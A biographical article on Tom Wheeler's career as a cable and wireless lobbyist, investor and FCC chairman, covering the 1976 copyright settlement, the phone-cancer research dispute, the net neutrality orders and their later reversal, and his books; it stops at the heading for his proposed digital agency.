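# Tom Wheeler: from telecom lobbyist to FCC chair to advocate of AI regulation

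## Trade associations, start-ups and venture capital, 1969 to 2013

Tom Wheeler (born 1946) is an American former lobbyist and regulator who writes on technology policy. He ran the main US trade associations for cable television and then for mobile phones, started and invested in technology companies, and chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from November 2013 to January 2017. He has since held posts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and at Harvard, where he has called for a new federal agency to supervise dominant digital companies and has extended the idea to artificial intelligence. He worked for the owners of communications networks for much of his career, and he often uses the history of those networks to support his arguments.

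The FCC is the five-member US agency that regulates telephone, broadcast, cable, satellite and, at times, internet access. Companies in an industry pay a trade association to represent them before government and the public. A common carrier is a network that must by law serve everyone on non-discriminatory terms, as telephone companies had to.

### Groceries, then cable

In 1969, after working on a losing Democratic Senate campaign, Wheeler moved from Ohio to Washington to join the Grocery Manufacturers of America, which lobbied for makers of brand-name supermarket goods. George Koch led the association, and Wheeler rose over seven years to run its congressional and public relations, by his own account in Syndeo Institute's *Thomas Wheeler* (2000), an oral history recorded for a cable industry archive. The interview is the fullest source on his early career. He gave it while he was head of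 the wireless lobby, so it is more useful for learning how he worked than for judging whether his clients deserved to win.

In 1976 he became executive vice president of the National Cable Television Association (NCTA), under Robert Schmidt. The oral history and Syndeo Institute's *Tom Wheeler*, a later profile, show that he became president in 1979 and stayed until 1984. Ballotpedia's *Tom Wheeler* instead says he was chief executive from 1970, and TVWeek's *Thomas Wheeler* (2003) says he led the association for eight years.

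The association had a poor reputation in Congress, partly because it had once reversed its position on a copyright bill during the Senate debate. Wheeler first changed the language of NCTA's filings at the FCC. He read every one, made the lawyers remove phrases like "in the instant case", and had them describe how a rule would affect consumers instead of the industry. The same arguments had to persuade members of Congress, who cared about their constituents.

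Then he organized constituents. Cable companies operated in almost every congressional district and billed their customers every month. NCTA would look for someone at the local cable system who could reach the member of Congress, then for the system's business contacts, such as its truck dealer, and invite the member to meet them all. To avoid looking foolish, the member had to learn the issue, either from cable's point of view or well enough to rebut it. Wheeler said that Hollywood, cable's usual opponent, had only one district, while cable had 435. When Tim Wirth, a new congressman from Denver, told Schmidt and Wheeler that they were hopeless lobbyists, Wheeler flew to Denver and organized Wirth's voters.

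Wheeler said a trade association executive spends 80% of the time building a coalition within the industry in order to have something to advocate in the other 20%. He called most associations "the greatest fraud ever perpetrated on management" because their boards consisted of delegates guessing at what their bosses wanted. He insisted on having chief executives on the board instead.

Wheeler learned early to present disputes between companies as questions about the public, and he kept doing so after he stopped representing those clients. This did not make him a consumer advocate at the time, since a filing rewritten around the viewer was still meant to get the cable operator what it wanted.

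### The copyright settlement of 1976

Cable systems received television broadcasts and sent them by wire to subscribers, paying nothing to the owners of the programs. The Supreme Court had twice held that the Copyright Act did not cover this. These legal victories were a political burden because broadcasters and film studios could call the operators pirates and argue that, as long as cable took programs for free, the FCC should keep limiting which distant stations a system could import and what it could show from them.

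Schmidt and some of the larger operators concluded that they should pay to settle the dispute. Many of the industry's pioneers refused, and one faction eventually broke away to form a rival association. Senator John McClellan, who controlled the copyright bill, told the sides to divide the money themselves. Wheeler observed that Congress would much rather ratify a split between businesses than decide a question of principle. The resulting law let operators keep the right to retransmit in exchange for royalties on a fixed schedule, and a new Copyright Royalty Tribunal distributed the money.

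Wheeler called this the seminal policy event in cable's development. Once operators paid, the restrictions had no intellectual basis left and survived only because of their sponsors' political influence. But in Syndeo Institute's *James P. Mooney III* (2002), James Mooney, the lobbyist who later succeeded Wheeler at NCTA, remembered the cable clause as a minor part of a copyright act whose main fight was between librarians and publishers. By 1981 the studios were trying to reopen the terms. Wheeler gave the credit to Schmidt, which is fair, since Wheeler had only just arrived. Still, he was impressed that an industry had taken on a legal obligation and got room to grow in return.

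Cable companies had two other fights with incumbents in those years. Telephone companies owned most of the poles on which cable had to hang its wires, and they either asked a ruinous price or offered a contract that let them decide what the cable could carry. The poles were an essential facility, one whose owner can keep rivals out of a market. After a rural cooperative tore down a cable and chopped it up, NCTA carried the one-foot pieces around Congress, and in 1978 it won a law that sent disputes over pole rates to the FCC. Broadcasters had persuaded the FCC to bar pay channels from showing films between two and ten years old, a rule that lasted until HBO defeated it in court. Wheeler had therefore seen competitors shut out both by the owner of a facility and by a regulator acting on an incumbent's behalf.

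### The Cable Act of 1984

Cities charged cable companies heavily for the franchises they needed to wire the streets, and some also asked for trees and libraries. Mooney admitted that the operators, who outbid one another with promises, were "willing victims". Investors worried more that some city officials thought a company had no claim to keep its franchise when the term ended, usually after fifteen years. The industry wanted Congress to limit the fees and programming cities could demand, deregulate its rates, and make renewal reasonably secure.

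Around 1981, NCTA's board decided to seek a law. Wheeler, Mooney and the lawyer Chuck Walsh bargained with the cities for about eighteen months and reached a deal, which operators at a meeting in Los Angeles denounced as a giveaway. A few sued their own association, alleging First Amendment violations and racketeering. In June 1984 a court ruling in another case undid the agreement. Wheeler had already announced that he was leaving, and Mooney took over about two weeks after the ruling. Mooney brought both sides back to negotiate in September and got the bill through in the last hours of the session. The Act is therefore partly Wheeler's work, since he opened the campaign and negotiated its framework, though Mooney negotiated the final bargain.

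The industry got most of what it wanted. Rate regulation was to lapse after two years, and franchise renewal became secure enough for banks to lend against. But cities kept substantial power over new franchises, and many existing obligations stayed in force.

Eight years later Congress reversed much of it with the Cable Act of 1992. Wheeler traced the act to the industry's decision to abandon an image campaign, the Council on Cable Information, which let others shape its public image. Mooney, who fought the bill and lost, also blamed a coalition of broadcasters and other rivals, but he conceded that rates had risen far faster than inflation and that complaints about service were "very valid". Mooney's explanation is more convincing, because advertising seems unlikely to have made up for the higher bills.

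### NABU and the lesson of the closed network

Wheeler left NCTA to run NABU, a Canadian-backed company that sent software and games to home computers over an unused cable channel. He hoped to build "the HBO of data". The service in Alexandria, Virginia, had signed up about 5% of its potential customers when its main backer, the property developer Robert Campeau, cut off funding. Campeau believed that a technology venture was depressing his share price. Wheeler tried and failed to sell the business in Japan. NABU closed within six months of his arrival, according to TVWeek, though other sources say it closed in 1986. Wheeler remembered taking a call in Japan while the cable bill was on the Senate floor, which would date the loss of funding to the autumn of 1984.

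Wheeler drew on NABU's failure when he was FCC chairman. He told CNET's *Net Fix* how his team had looked down on Steve Case, whose nearby start-up used slow telephone lines and became America Online. In a 2015 article announcing rules for internet providers, he explained the companies' different outcomes: "The phone network was open whereas the cable networks were closed." Anyone could reach customers by telephone, but NABU needed each cable company's consent.

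The economist Scott Wallsten disputed this in the Technology Policy Institute's *The NABU Network*. Other computer networks of the early 1980s failed too, even though they ran over telephone lines. NABU offered little online, required a $299 computer, and ran on cable systems that handled upstream traffic badly. A service with few users also attracts few applications, which keeps more users from joining. Wheeler's own account from 2000 also counts against the later lesson, because in it he said that the technology worked and customers were accepting it, blamed Campeau, and did not mention closed networks. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a company that must negotiate access to every cable system grows slowly and depends on its backer for longer. But Wheeler seems to have drawn the lesson about openness afterwards, when he had a rule to defend.

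Wheeler and a NABU colleague later licensed a British system for showing pictures and text on television and turned it into a channel of video classified advertisements, which failed when credit became scarce in the early 1990s. He helped start Request Television and joined a company that sold transatlantic capacity on NASA satellites. He also belonged to a group that won a government lottery for a rural cellular license covering the area around Fort Wayne, Indiana. He said that some of his ventures during those eight years worked and "a lot" didn't.

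### The wireless association and the 1996 Act

In 1992 Wheeler became president of the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA). Biographies say he stayed until 2004, but TVWeek reported in September 2003 that he would leave that November and that he was paid $1.3 million the previous year.

The Wireless History Foundation, which has honored Wheeler, credits him with uniting the industry behind two laws, including the 1993 budget act, which let the FCC auction radio frequencies. But according to a trade press report of the time, RCR Wireless' *Wheeler Wrestles to Create Consensus Under the Wireless Tent*, he had quarreled publicly with the newer digital carriers over the rules for their entry and had lost. He then invited them to join CTIA. He would later champion competition as a regulator, though in wireless it had begun partly through a policy he had opposed.

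The other law was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Wheeler returned to in 2026 when writing about AI. Under its central bargain, the regional Bell companies, which had inherited AT&T's local monopolies on wired telephone service, had to open their networks to competitors and could sell long-distance service once they had met a 14-point checklist. The Act also relaxed the 1992 controls on cable rates and separated "telecommunications services", which carry common carrier duties, from "information services", which do not. The FCC's later battles over internet access were about which category it belonged in.

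CTIA had narrower aims. It wanted help with antenna towers, which local governments often resisted, and an exemption for wireless companies from the common carrier rules that Congress was writing for the Bells. Both chambers' bills contained the exemption. According to RCR Wireless' *D.C. Notebook*, an amendment on the resale of cellular service threatened it, but the sponsor withdrew the amendment after Wheeler intervened moments before it came up. Wheeler stayed out of the fight over the Bell checklist, which he called "that holy war" in RCR Wireless' *Wheeler*.

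The industry won a partial victory on towers. Section 704 of the Act preserves local zoning authority, but local rules may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" wireless service, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Some towns responded with moratoria on new towers. CTIA asked the FCC to override them, and Wheeler warned in RCR Wireless' *If Not Congress, Courts Will Settle Antenna Siting Controversies* that the disputes would otherwise spend years in litigation. He had made much the same request for cable, asking Washington to restrain local governments so a national network could be built.

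### Research on phones and cancer

The most serious charge against Wheeler's record at CTIA concerns scientific research. In early 1993, a Florida man's lawsuit blaming a cellular phone for his wife's brain tumor drew national attention. Wheeler chose the epidemiologist George Carlo to run Wireless Technology Research, a research program that the industry funded with about $28 million over six years.

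Carlo turned against his sponsor in a book he published with the journalist Martin Schram in 2000, which Gregson (2000) summarized in *Carlo book points finger at CTIA, Wheeler*. Carlo and Schram portrayed Wheeler as bent on controlling publicity while he advertised the research as independent. They wrote that at a meeting in July 1993 he found Carlo's cautious wording too weak and said, "We need to say phones are safe." They also accused him of getting safety advice to consumers weakened and of proposing to move the program into CTIA's own foundation. Carlo alleged that CTIA had spent $6 million of research money on other things, but did not document where it went.

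Wheeler defended the research program by pointing to its structure. In a letter printed in *CTIA Comments* (Gregson, 1996), he noted that the money passed through a blind trust and that an outside peer review board and the Harvard School of Public Health gave guidance. Neither CTIA nor the manufacturers were in charge, he wrote, "by design". When Carlo announced worrying findings in 1999, Wheeler replied, in a letter quoted by Multinational Monitor, that Carlo had told CTIA's board the findings posed no public health threat and had never handed over the studies.

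Carlo had a personal stake in the dispute. He was claiming money from CTIA when the book appeared, and he had lost time and goodwill. Gregson (1997), in *Carlo*, reported that four years and $15 million had produced no results on biological effects, and found critics who blamed both men. But one part of the case does not depend on Carlo's memory of private meetings. In July 1993 an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reprimanded Wheeler for saying publicly, before the new research had been done, that the industry expected it to find phones safe.

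Later evidence has been more reassuring about phone safety. GAO's *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001), from the congressional audit office, reported a consensus among health agencies that research had not shown harm but could not yet rule out risk. Wheeler praised the report and agreed that more study was needed. The World Health Organization's cancer agency rated phone radiation "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011, according to eWeek's *Wireless Industry Questions WHO Report on Mobile Phone Cancer Risk*. A large international study behind that rating had found no general increase in cancer among users, but it did not rule out a slight rise in tumors among the heaviest users. Asked about the affair for a 2018 magazine investigation, reposted in Templeton Watch's *How big wireless made us think that* (2018), Wheeler would say on the record only that he had always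 taken scientific guidance from the FDA. His reply bears more on whether phones are dangerous than on Carlo's complaint, which was about an industry managing research into its own product.

### Investor, adviser and blogger

After CTIA, Wheeler became a managing director of Core Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that backed young internet companies. He joined in 2004 according to Ballotpedia, or 2005 according to an interview by Debra Baker, a trade magazine editor, and stayed until 2013. He also sat on corporate boards, including that of the internet provider EarthLink. In the interview he predicted that networks might one day earn more from knowing what each customer sent and received than from carrying the data. This knowledge would make advertising more precise, "subject to appropriate privacy protections". When asked whether large operators might use online television to squeeze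 out small rivals, he said this was what the net neutrality debate was about.

Wheeler is in both the cable and wireless industries' halls of fame. An official FCC biography from his time as chairman, kept by the Computer History Museum, describes him as the only person in both. The Wireless History Foundation also names the Canadian executive Ted Rogers, so there are now two, though the biography may have been correct when it was published.

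Wheeler raised money for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and, after the election, led the transition team's work on science, technology, space and the arts. Susan Crawford and Kevin Werbach, two academics whom public interest groups trusted, worked under him.

In March 2011 AT&T, the second-largest US wireless carrier, agreed to buy the fourth-largest, T-Mobile USA, for $39 billion. Wheeler responded in an April 1 blog post, which Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge quotes at length in Wetmachine's *Would Tom Wheeler Really Have Approved The AT&T/T-Mo Merger*. Wheeler's model was the Kingsbury Commitment, the settlement a century earlier in which AT&T accepted public obligations and the government let its monopoly stand. Congress would not update the law, he reasoned, but AT&T would accept extensive conditions to get its merger. Those conditions could become "the de facto regulatory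 template for the wireless industry". The FCC could then apply them in later mergers and spectrum auctions, and companies already subject to them would find it harder to object. After the Justice Department sued to stop the deal, Wheeler complained that, perversely, "a government win means less regulation".

The reasoning resembles the copyright bargain of 1976, which also exchanged obligations for permission to grow. Approving the merger on these terms would have brought in new rules but eliminated a competitor. Public Knowledge had opposed the merger, arguing that such conditions are usually short-lived and that the FCC enforced them badly. AT&T gave up the bid that December, so Wheeler's template was never tested.

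Feld thought the plan was mistaken but sincere, and could just as easily read the posts as a sign that Wheeler wanted to regulate wireless carriers vigorously. His judgment carries some weight because he opposed the merger. Others took the same posts as proof that Wheeler still sided with his old employers, and said so when Obama chose him in 2013 to run the FCC.

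## Chairing the Federal Communications Commission, 2013 to 2017

### The nomination

Supporters and opponents of Wheeler's appointment both pointed to his years with the cable and wireless industries. Obama (2013) cited them as proof of expertise when he announced the choice on May 1 in *Remarks on the Nomination of Congressman Melvin L. Watt*. AT&T called Wheeler an "inspired pick" and Comcast also praised the choice, which did little to reassure people who expected him to favor his old employers. A New Yorker headline called him a bad pick, according to a 2016 Ars Technica article. He had also raised about $700,000 for Obama's two campaigns, according to Fortune (2013). Craig Aaron, who ran the media advocacy group Free Press, said in the group's *Obama to Name Tom Wheeler as New FCC Chairman* (2013) that "on paper" Wheeler did not look like someone who would stand up to industry giants,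 though he could still prove his critics wrong.

On April 9, according to Marketing Dive, eleven former officials and public interest advocates wrote to Obama in support of Wheeler, while Senator Jay Rockefeller was promoting Jessica Rosenworcel, already an FCC commissioner. Benton Institute's *Liberals, former officials back Wheeler for FCC chief* lists Susan Crawford, Kevin Werbach, the public interest lawyer Andy Schwartzman and the former officials Larry Irving and Phil Verveer among the signers. They promised that he would bring "an open mind". Some of them had ties to Wheeler. Crawford and Werbach had worked under him in the 2008 transition, and Verveer became one of his senior aides at the FCC. But Crawford had just written a book attacking the cable industry's market power, so she had little reason to vouch for someone from that industry.

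At his Senate hearing on June 18, Wheeler said he had been an advocate for specific points of view and that, if confirmed, "my client will be the American public". Benton Institute's *What Did We Learn at the Wheeler Nomination Hearing?* relays the journalist Timothy Lee's argument that Wheeler had no future employer to please because he was rich and close to retirement. Wheeler backed away from his 2011 blog posts about using the AT&T merger to regulate the wireless industry, calling them "hypothetical musing".

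His written answers to John Thune, the committee's senior Republican, mattered more later. Thune asked him to close a dormant FCC proceeding on whether to treat internet access as a common carrier service, and Wheeler declined to commit himself. Thune then asked whether, if the courts struck down the existing net neutrality rules, he would seek direction from Congress before attempting new ones, and Wheeler gave a one-word answer, "Yes," in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2013).

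Senator Ted Cruz held up the confirmation vote until Wheeler assured him that disclosure rules for political advertising were not a priority. The Senate confirmed Wheeler unanimously on October 29, and he took office on November 4.

The prediction that Wheeler would favor the industries he had lobbied for proved wrong. By 2016 both of the associations he had led were suing the FCC over his main decision. He told Ars Technica that this should have surprised no one, since he had always worked "with the insurgent, not the incumbent", and that cable and wireless became incumbents only after he had left them. His description is fair for cable in 1976 but less convincing for the wireless carriers of 2003.

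### The fast-lane proposal

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block or slow particular lawful traffic, or sell priority to it. The FCC adopted a version in 2010, and Verizon sued. On January 14, 2014, ten weeks into Wheeler's term, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down most of that version.

The judges agreed that providers had the means and motive to restrict traffic, and that the FCC could regulate them under section 706 of the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which concerns the spread of broadband. They objected to the legal mechanism because the rules against blocking and discrimination amounted to common carrier duties, which the FCC could not impose while it classified broadband as an "information service". The FCC could therefore write weaker rules under section 706, or reclassify broadband and write strong ones. CommLawBlog explained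 that the weaker rules meant letting providers strike "commercially reasonable" deals with the companies whose content they carried.

Wheeler chose the weaker route, and the plan leaked on April 23. Providers would have to give every subscriber a baseline service and could not block anything, but they could sell preferential treatment to companies like Netflix, subject to case-by-case review. Time reported that net neutrality advocates reacted angrily. Wheeler called the claim that he was abandoning the open internet "flat-out wrong".

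He defended the plan in a blog post (Benton Institute, *Finding the Best Path Forward to Protect the Open Internet*). He wrote that a provider would fail the test if it degraded ordinary service to create a fast lane, gave exclusive priority to its own sports channel, or made new services pay special fees to be seen. He preferred section 706 because the court had outlined that approach and reclassification would bring more years of litigation. On April 30 he addressed the subject first in a speech to the cable association he had once run (Wheeler, 2014, *Remarks of Tom Wheeler*). He also warned that spring that he would not hesitate to use Title II, the part of the Communications Act of 1934 that sets common carrier duties, "if warranted" (Benton Institute, *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler*).

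The plan was weak because a small company would have to find out that a rival had bought an advantage, and then persuade the FCC that the deal was unreasonable. By mid-May, 35,000 comments had arrived, and the other two Democrats on the FCC had doubts. Wheeler toughened the draft, according to *US revising Internet rules after public backlash* (2014), a news report of May 13. *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2014), the version the FCC voted on two days later, kept the "commercially reasonable" test but asked whether to ban paid priority outright and described both section 706 and Title II as viable. It passed 3–2, with Mignon Clyburn joining Wheeler, Rosenworcel concurring, and the Republicans Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly dissenting, according to an FCC release (2014).

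In June the comedian John Oliver devoted a segment of his television show to the proposal and urged viewers to submit comments. He compared putting Wheeler in charge to hiring a dingo as a babysitter. In *Statement by Chairman Wheeler Regarding Public Comment on the Open Internet Proceeding*, Wheeler (2014) counted 1,062,000 comments by July 18. The total reached about 3.7 million by mid-September.

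On November 10 Obama publicly asked the FCC to put broadband under Title II and to ban blocking, throttling and paid priority. In *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler's Statement on President Barack Obama's Statement*, Wheeler (2014) called this "an important and welcome addition to the record". By early January he was signaling that he would propose much the same thing, and the FCC adopted his proposal on February 26, 2015, again by 3–2 on party lines. Most of the rules took effect on June 12, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Landmark Open Internet Order Released by FCC* (2015).

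### How the 2015 order worked

The FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) depended on reclassifying broadband access as a "telecommunications service" subject to Title II. Ten years earlier, in the *Brand X* case, the Supreme Court had let the FCC make the opposite choice because the statute was ambiguous and the agency could interpret it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, reasoning that a pizzeria that delivers is offering delivery even though it also makes the pizza. The FCC now extended the comparison to a pizzeria whose drivers bring food from any restaurant in the neighborhood. It reasoned that broadband was a transmission service because people now bought a connection to reach other companies' services rather than to use the provider's own homepage and email.

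Three bans followed, covering both fixed and mobile service. A provider could not block lawful content, applications, services or harmless devices, slow or degrade lawful traffic because of its content or source ("throttling"), or favor some traffic in exchange for payment or to benefit an affiliate. The first two bans made an exception for "reasonable network management", such as dealing with congestion. The third had no such exception because the FCC regarded selling priority as a business practice with no engineering purpose. The FCC conceded that some paid priority might do good, but judged that small companies could not easily fight each deal and that no one could measure the innovation the deals would discourage. Verizon had helped the FCC's case by telling the appeals court that it would be exploring such deals if not for the 2010 rules.

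A general conduct standard covered practices the bans did not. Providers could not "unreasonably interfere with or unreasonably disadvantage" users trying to reach lawful content, or the companies trying to reach users. The FCC would apply the standard case by case, considering factors such as competition, free expression, innovation and customer control. The unpopular 2014 plan had also centered on case-by-case judgment, but it would have used that judgment to decide whether to allow paid priority, which the FCC banned in 2015.

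The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the bans but warned before the vote that such an open-ended standard could give the FCC too much discretion. The main test of the standard was "zero-rating", in which a provider exempts certain services from a customer's data limit. The FCC neither banned nor approved the practice in 2015. In January 2017, its staff concluded that AT&T's program, which let the company favor its own video service, probably broke the standard, but the next chairman withdrew that finding within a month, so it had no effect. The flexible standard let the FCC address a practice it had not foreseen, but reaching a conclusion took almost two years.

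Title II had been written for a telephone monopoly, and much of it made little sense for broadband. The FCC used its forbearance power, which lets it decline to apply parts of the statute, to set aside more than 700 regulations and 27 provisions by one count in the order, or 30 by another. Providers did not have to file their prices for approval, follow accounting rules or lease their lines to competitors. Free Press (2015) noted in its guide to the order that the FCC kept sections 201 and 202, which forbid unreasonable practices and unjust discrimination, along with customer privacy and universal service. The FCC also kept section 224, the utility pole access law that Wheeler's cable association had won in 1978.

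The main economic objection was that common carrier status would discourage companies from building networks. The FCC replied that mobile voice service had operated under a light version of Title II since 1994 while the industry invested more than $271 billion. Four days after leaving office, Wheeler dismissed the objection more bluntly in a conversation with Crawford at Harvard, Berkman Klein Center's *US Communications at a Crossroads*. He had used the same argument at CTIA, the wireless association, when it fought a rule letting customers keep their phone numbers after switching carriers. No one could publicly defend trapping customers, so he had said the rule would divert money from building networks. He called the argument "balderdash" and said using it was the least proud moment of his public policy life.

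His confession shows that companies make the claim whether or not it is true, which is a reason to doubt it but does not prove it false. Wheeler added that investment had risen since the order. That does not disprove the claim either, because no one knows how much the companies would have spent without the rules.

### Why Wheeler changed position

Wheeler described the summer of 2014 to Crawford as "kind of a Damascus Road experience". He had realized that section 706 would not be enough, and he was looking for a form of Title II that would not impose all the telephone rules. Then he remembered that in 1993 the wireless industry had asked Congress for common carrier status with most of the old requirements removed. The order supports part of this account, since it repeatedly cites the wireless precedent. But the precedent explains the form of Title II he adopted better than the timing of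 his decision.

Republicans suspected that the White House had improperly influenced the rules. At a House hearing in March 2015 they disclosed that Wheeler had met senior White House aides nine times while the FCC was drafting them. Wheeler said the rules had not come up. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, doubted that they had met so often without discussing the most important item on the FCC's agenda. In a 2016 report based on internal emails, Republican staff of the Senate's homeland security committee argued that FCC staff had been working on a hybrid plan, with Title II covering only part of the service, and set it aside after Obama spoke. The FCC's inspector general also investigated and found no evidence of secret deals, promises or threats.

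Presidents may publicly give the FCC their opinion, but Congress designed the agency so that its chairman need not obey them. Wheeler told Crawford that early in his term, he and the transportation secretary agreed on how to handle phone calls on airplanes. Within an hour, the White House had overruled the secretary, a member of the cabinet, but it could not overrule Wheeler. Still, when Crawford asked whether the FCC was insulated from politics, he answered, "Of course not." A 2025 executive order has since challenged the agency's independence from the White House.

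Wheeler had kept Title II available as an option since April, so Obama did not introduce the idea. Wheeler's claim that the president did not decide the outcome is harder to accept in full, because in the same conversation he said that Obama had come out for Title II "and so we were able to put together three votes". Obama's statement probably did not persuade Wheeler to support common carriage, but it made the full version politically possible and a compromise very hard to defend.

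Wheeler had promised Thune that he would seek direction from Congress before trying to write rules again. Congress had passed no legislation on the issue when he proposed new rules four months after the court ruling.

### Privacy and cybersecurity

Reclassification created a gap in privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has no authority over common carriers, so it lost authority over broadband providers. The FCC had kept section 222 of Title II, which protects customer information, but the detailed rules under that section concerned telephone calls. Wheeler said in the Berkman Klein Center conversation that if he telephoned Air France, his carrier could not sell that fact to a hotel in Paris, but if he visited the airline's website on the same phone, over the same network, the carrier could.

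On October 27, 2016, the FCC voted 3–2 to require internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling sensitive data, including location, health and financial details, browsing history and app use. Customers could opt out of most other uses. Wheeler was restricting a business whose growth he had predicted as an investor. Pai objected that Google and Facebook collected much of the same information and faced only the FTC's looser standards. The rules did treat the companies inconsistently, although a customer can avoid a website more easily than the only fast internet provider in town.

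Most of Wheeler's cybersecurity measures were voluntary for companies, although Columbia Journalism Review's *Tom Wheeler* (2021) also credits him with cybersecurity rules. In June 2014 he asked network companies to manage their own risks and demonstrate results, and said regulation would follow if they failed. An industry advisory council responded in March 2015 with guidance on adapting the government's general cybersecurity framework to communications networks. The privacy order, however, required reasonable data security and notice of breaches, and a July 2016 decision on 5G frequencies required license holders to file a statement of their security plans.

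### Mergers and a defeat over city networks

Wheeler's FCC stopped two large mergers without voting on either. Sprint and T-Mobile dropped their plan to merge in August 2014, before filing an application, because officials had made clear they wanted to keep four national wireless carriers. Comcast abandoned its $45 billion purchase of Time Warner Cable in April 2015, after FCC staff recommended sending it to a formal hearing and the Justice Department prepared to oppose it. Wheeler told Crawford that the FCC and the department's antitrust division had never worked better together.

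The FCC approved two other deals with conditions. In July 2015 AT&T bought the satellite company DirecTV and promised to extend fiber lines to 12.5 million locations. In May 2016, over Pai's dissent, the FCC let Charter buy Time Warner Cable and a smaller company on the condition that for seven years it would not impose data limits or charge online video companies to connect to its network. The 2015 order had not banned either practice, and on connections between networks the FCC had said it would "watch, learn, and act as required". Wheeler therefore used a merger to impose terms he had not put into a general rule, much as he had suggested in 2011, an idea he disowned in 2013. The conditions bound only Charter, and he did not try to extend them to the rest of the industry.

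Wheeler lost outright on municipal broadband. About twenty states restricted cities from building their own internet networks, often after lobbying by cable and telephone companies, and Crawford had urged him to challenge these restrictions when he became chairman. On the same day as the net neutrality vote, and by the same 3–2 margin, the FCC overrode laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that kept the city networks of Chattanooga and Wilson from expanding. Wheeler, who as a lobbyist had wanted the federal government to restrain local governments, now wanted it to free them to compete with cable and telephone companies. In August 2016 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision. The judges reasoned that cities are creations of their states and that section 706 did not clearly authorize a federal agency to intervene between a state and its cities.

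A plan to let viewers watch cable channels without renting the company's set-top box also failed. Wheeler had a party-line majority but could not secure a third vote for the final version, and he pulled it from the agenda in September 2016. Techdirt's *From Dingo To Net Neutrality Hero*, by a writer who had expected little of him, cited the plan as one reason to call him perhaps the most consumer-friendly head the FCC had ever had. Wheeler said Pai had canceled their regular private meetings for the last eighteen months or more.

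### What survived

In the net neutrality order's first court test, on June 14, 2016, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld all of it, 2–1, including the general conduct standard, which opponents had attacked as too vague. The majority held that the FCC could reasonably classify broadband as a telecommunications service, without deciding whether it was one. The same deference to the agency would protect a later FCC that reached the opposite conclusion.

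Donald Trump made Pai chairman in January 2017. Congress then repealed the privacy rules under a statute that lets it cancel recent regulations by simple majority and forbids the agency to issue substantially similar ones. The Senate voted 50–48 and the House 215–205, and Trump signed the repeal on April 3, before the main consent requirements had taken effect. On December 14, the FCC voted 3–2 to return broadband to the information service category and drop the bans. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of that decision too, but it would not let the FCC forbid every state from writing its own rules.

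The merger decisions did not hold up much better. Sprint and T-Mobile merged in 2020 with the approval of Pai's FCC. That year the D.C. Circuit also threw out two of the Charter conditions, including the one on free connections.

The FCC, now chaired by Rosenworcel, who had voted for the 2015 order, restored Title II and the three bans on April 25, 2024, by another 3–2 vote. Two months later, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The FCC had relied on that deference to win in 2005, 2016 and 2019. The Sixth Circuit, which had already suspended the restored rules, read the statute for itself and ruled on January 2, 2025 that broadband is an information service. A future FCC cannot change that classification simply by voting, as earlier ones had.

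In a Shorenstein Center interview that September, Wheeler said that the courts upheld the rules and the Trump administration then "killed" them. His account is accurate about 2017 but omits that the rules were later restored and that judges then struck them down while Joe Biden was still president. In August 2025 Free Press and the other groups defending the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. That left the bans in force only in states that had adopted their own, such as California, whose 2018 law another federal appeals court upheld in 2022.

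## Brookings, Harvard and the proposal for a digital agency, 2017 to 2023

### Posts and outside interests

Wheeler left the FCC in January 2017 and went to Harvard Kennedy School. Its Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, appointed him Walter Shorenstein Media and Democracy Fellow for the 2017–18 academic year, to do research and teach a study group on public policy and new technology (Shorenstein Center, 2017). By August 2020 he was a senior fellow there and a visiting fellow at Brookings.

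Sources disagree about his Harvard post since then. Time still calls him a senior fellow at the Shorenstein Center. An undated biography in Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Regulation Program Fellows* gives him a joint appointment there and at the school's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government. But in September 2025 he told the Shorenstein Center that he was its "proud alumnus" and a former fellow. That November, Harvard Kennedy School's seminar notice *Big AI* (2025) listed him only as a senior research fellow at the Mossavar-Rahmani Center, which appears to be his present Harvard position. He remains a visiting fellow in Governance Studies at Brookings.

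Wheeler's Brookings profile discloses that he consults for Gerson Lehrman Group and Third Bridge, which sell investors and companies access to specialists. He also sits on the advisory board of RapidSOS, which passes data from phones and other devices to emergency call centers. An undated biography from the Wireless History Foundation adds a board seat at Actility, which makes networking technology for connected devices, and an advisory role at the consultancy Global Counsel. Neither biography names the clients he advises, so readers cannot tell whether any of them would gain from the rules he recommends.

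Brookings takes money from large technology companies and states that donors do not influence its scholars' conclusions. Wheeler has used his post there to argue for tighter control of such companies, so the donations have evidently not led him to side with them.

### Two books of history

*From Gutenberg to Google* (2019) covers the printing press, the railroad and the telegraph, then computers and the internet. Wheeler argues that each new network disrupted work and society before anyone had made rules for it. In *Techlash* (2023), a public Brookings discussion of his next book, he recalled the 2019 book's argument that a new technology transforms society through its "secondary effects" and never directly. On this view, regulators should pay more attention to how people and companies use a network than to how it works.

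*Techlash* (Wheeler, 2023) compares digital companies with the industrial firms of the Gilded Age, from the 1870s to the early twentieth century. Wheeler told the Brookings audience that in both periods new technology brought low prices and new products, but also created monopolies, made wealth unequal and ruined small businesses. Innovators and their investors make the rules at first. Wheeler considers this good because they can see where the technology is going, but he thinks government has to step in when their rules conflict with other people's rights.

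Wheeler argues that when Congress first created regulatory agencies, it copied the management of the companies they would oversee, with layers of supervisors making sure that everyone below them followed detailed rules. He wants regulators to work instead like digital companies, which release a product and keep revising it. Management style explains only part of why agencies are slow. The law also requires them to publish proposals, take comments and give reasons, which protects the people their decisions affect. Wheeler's proposal keeps those requirements.

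### The case for a new agency

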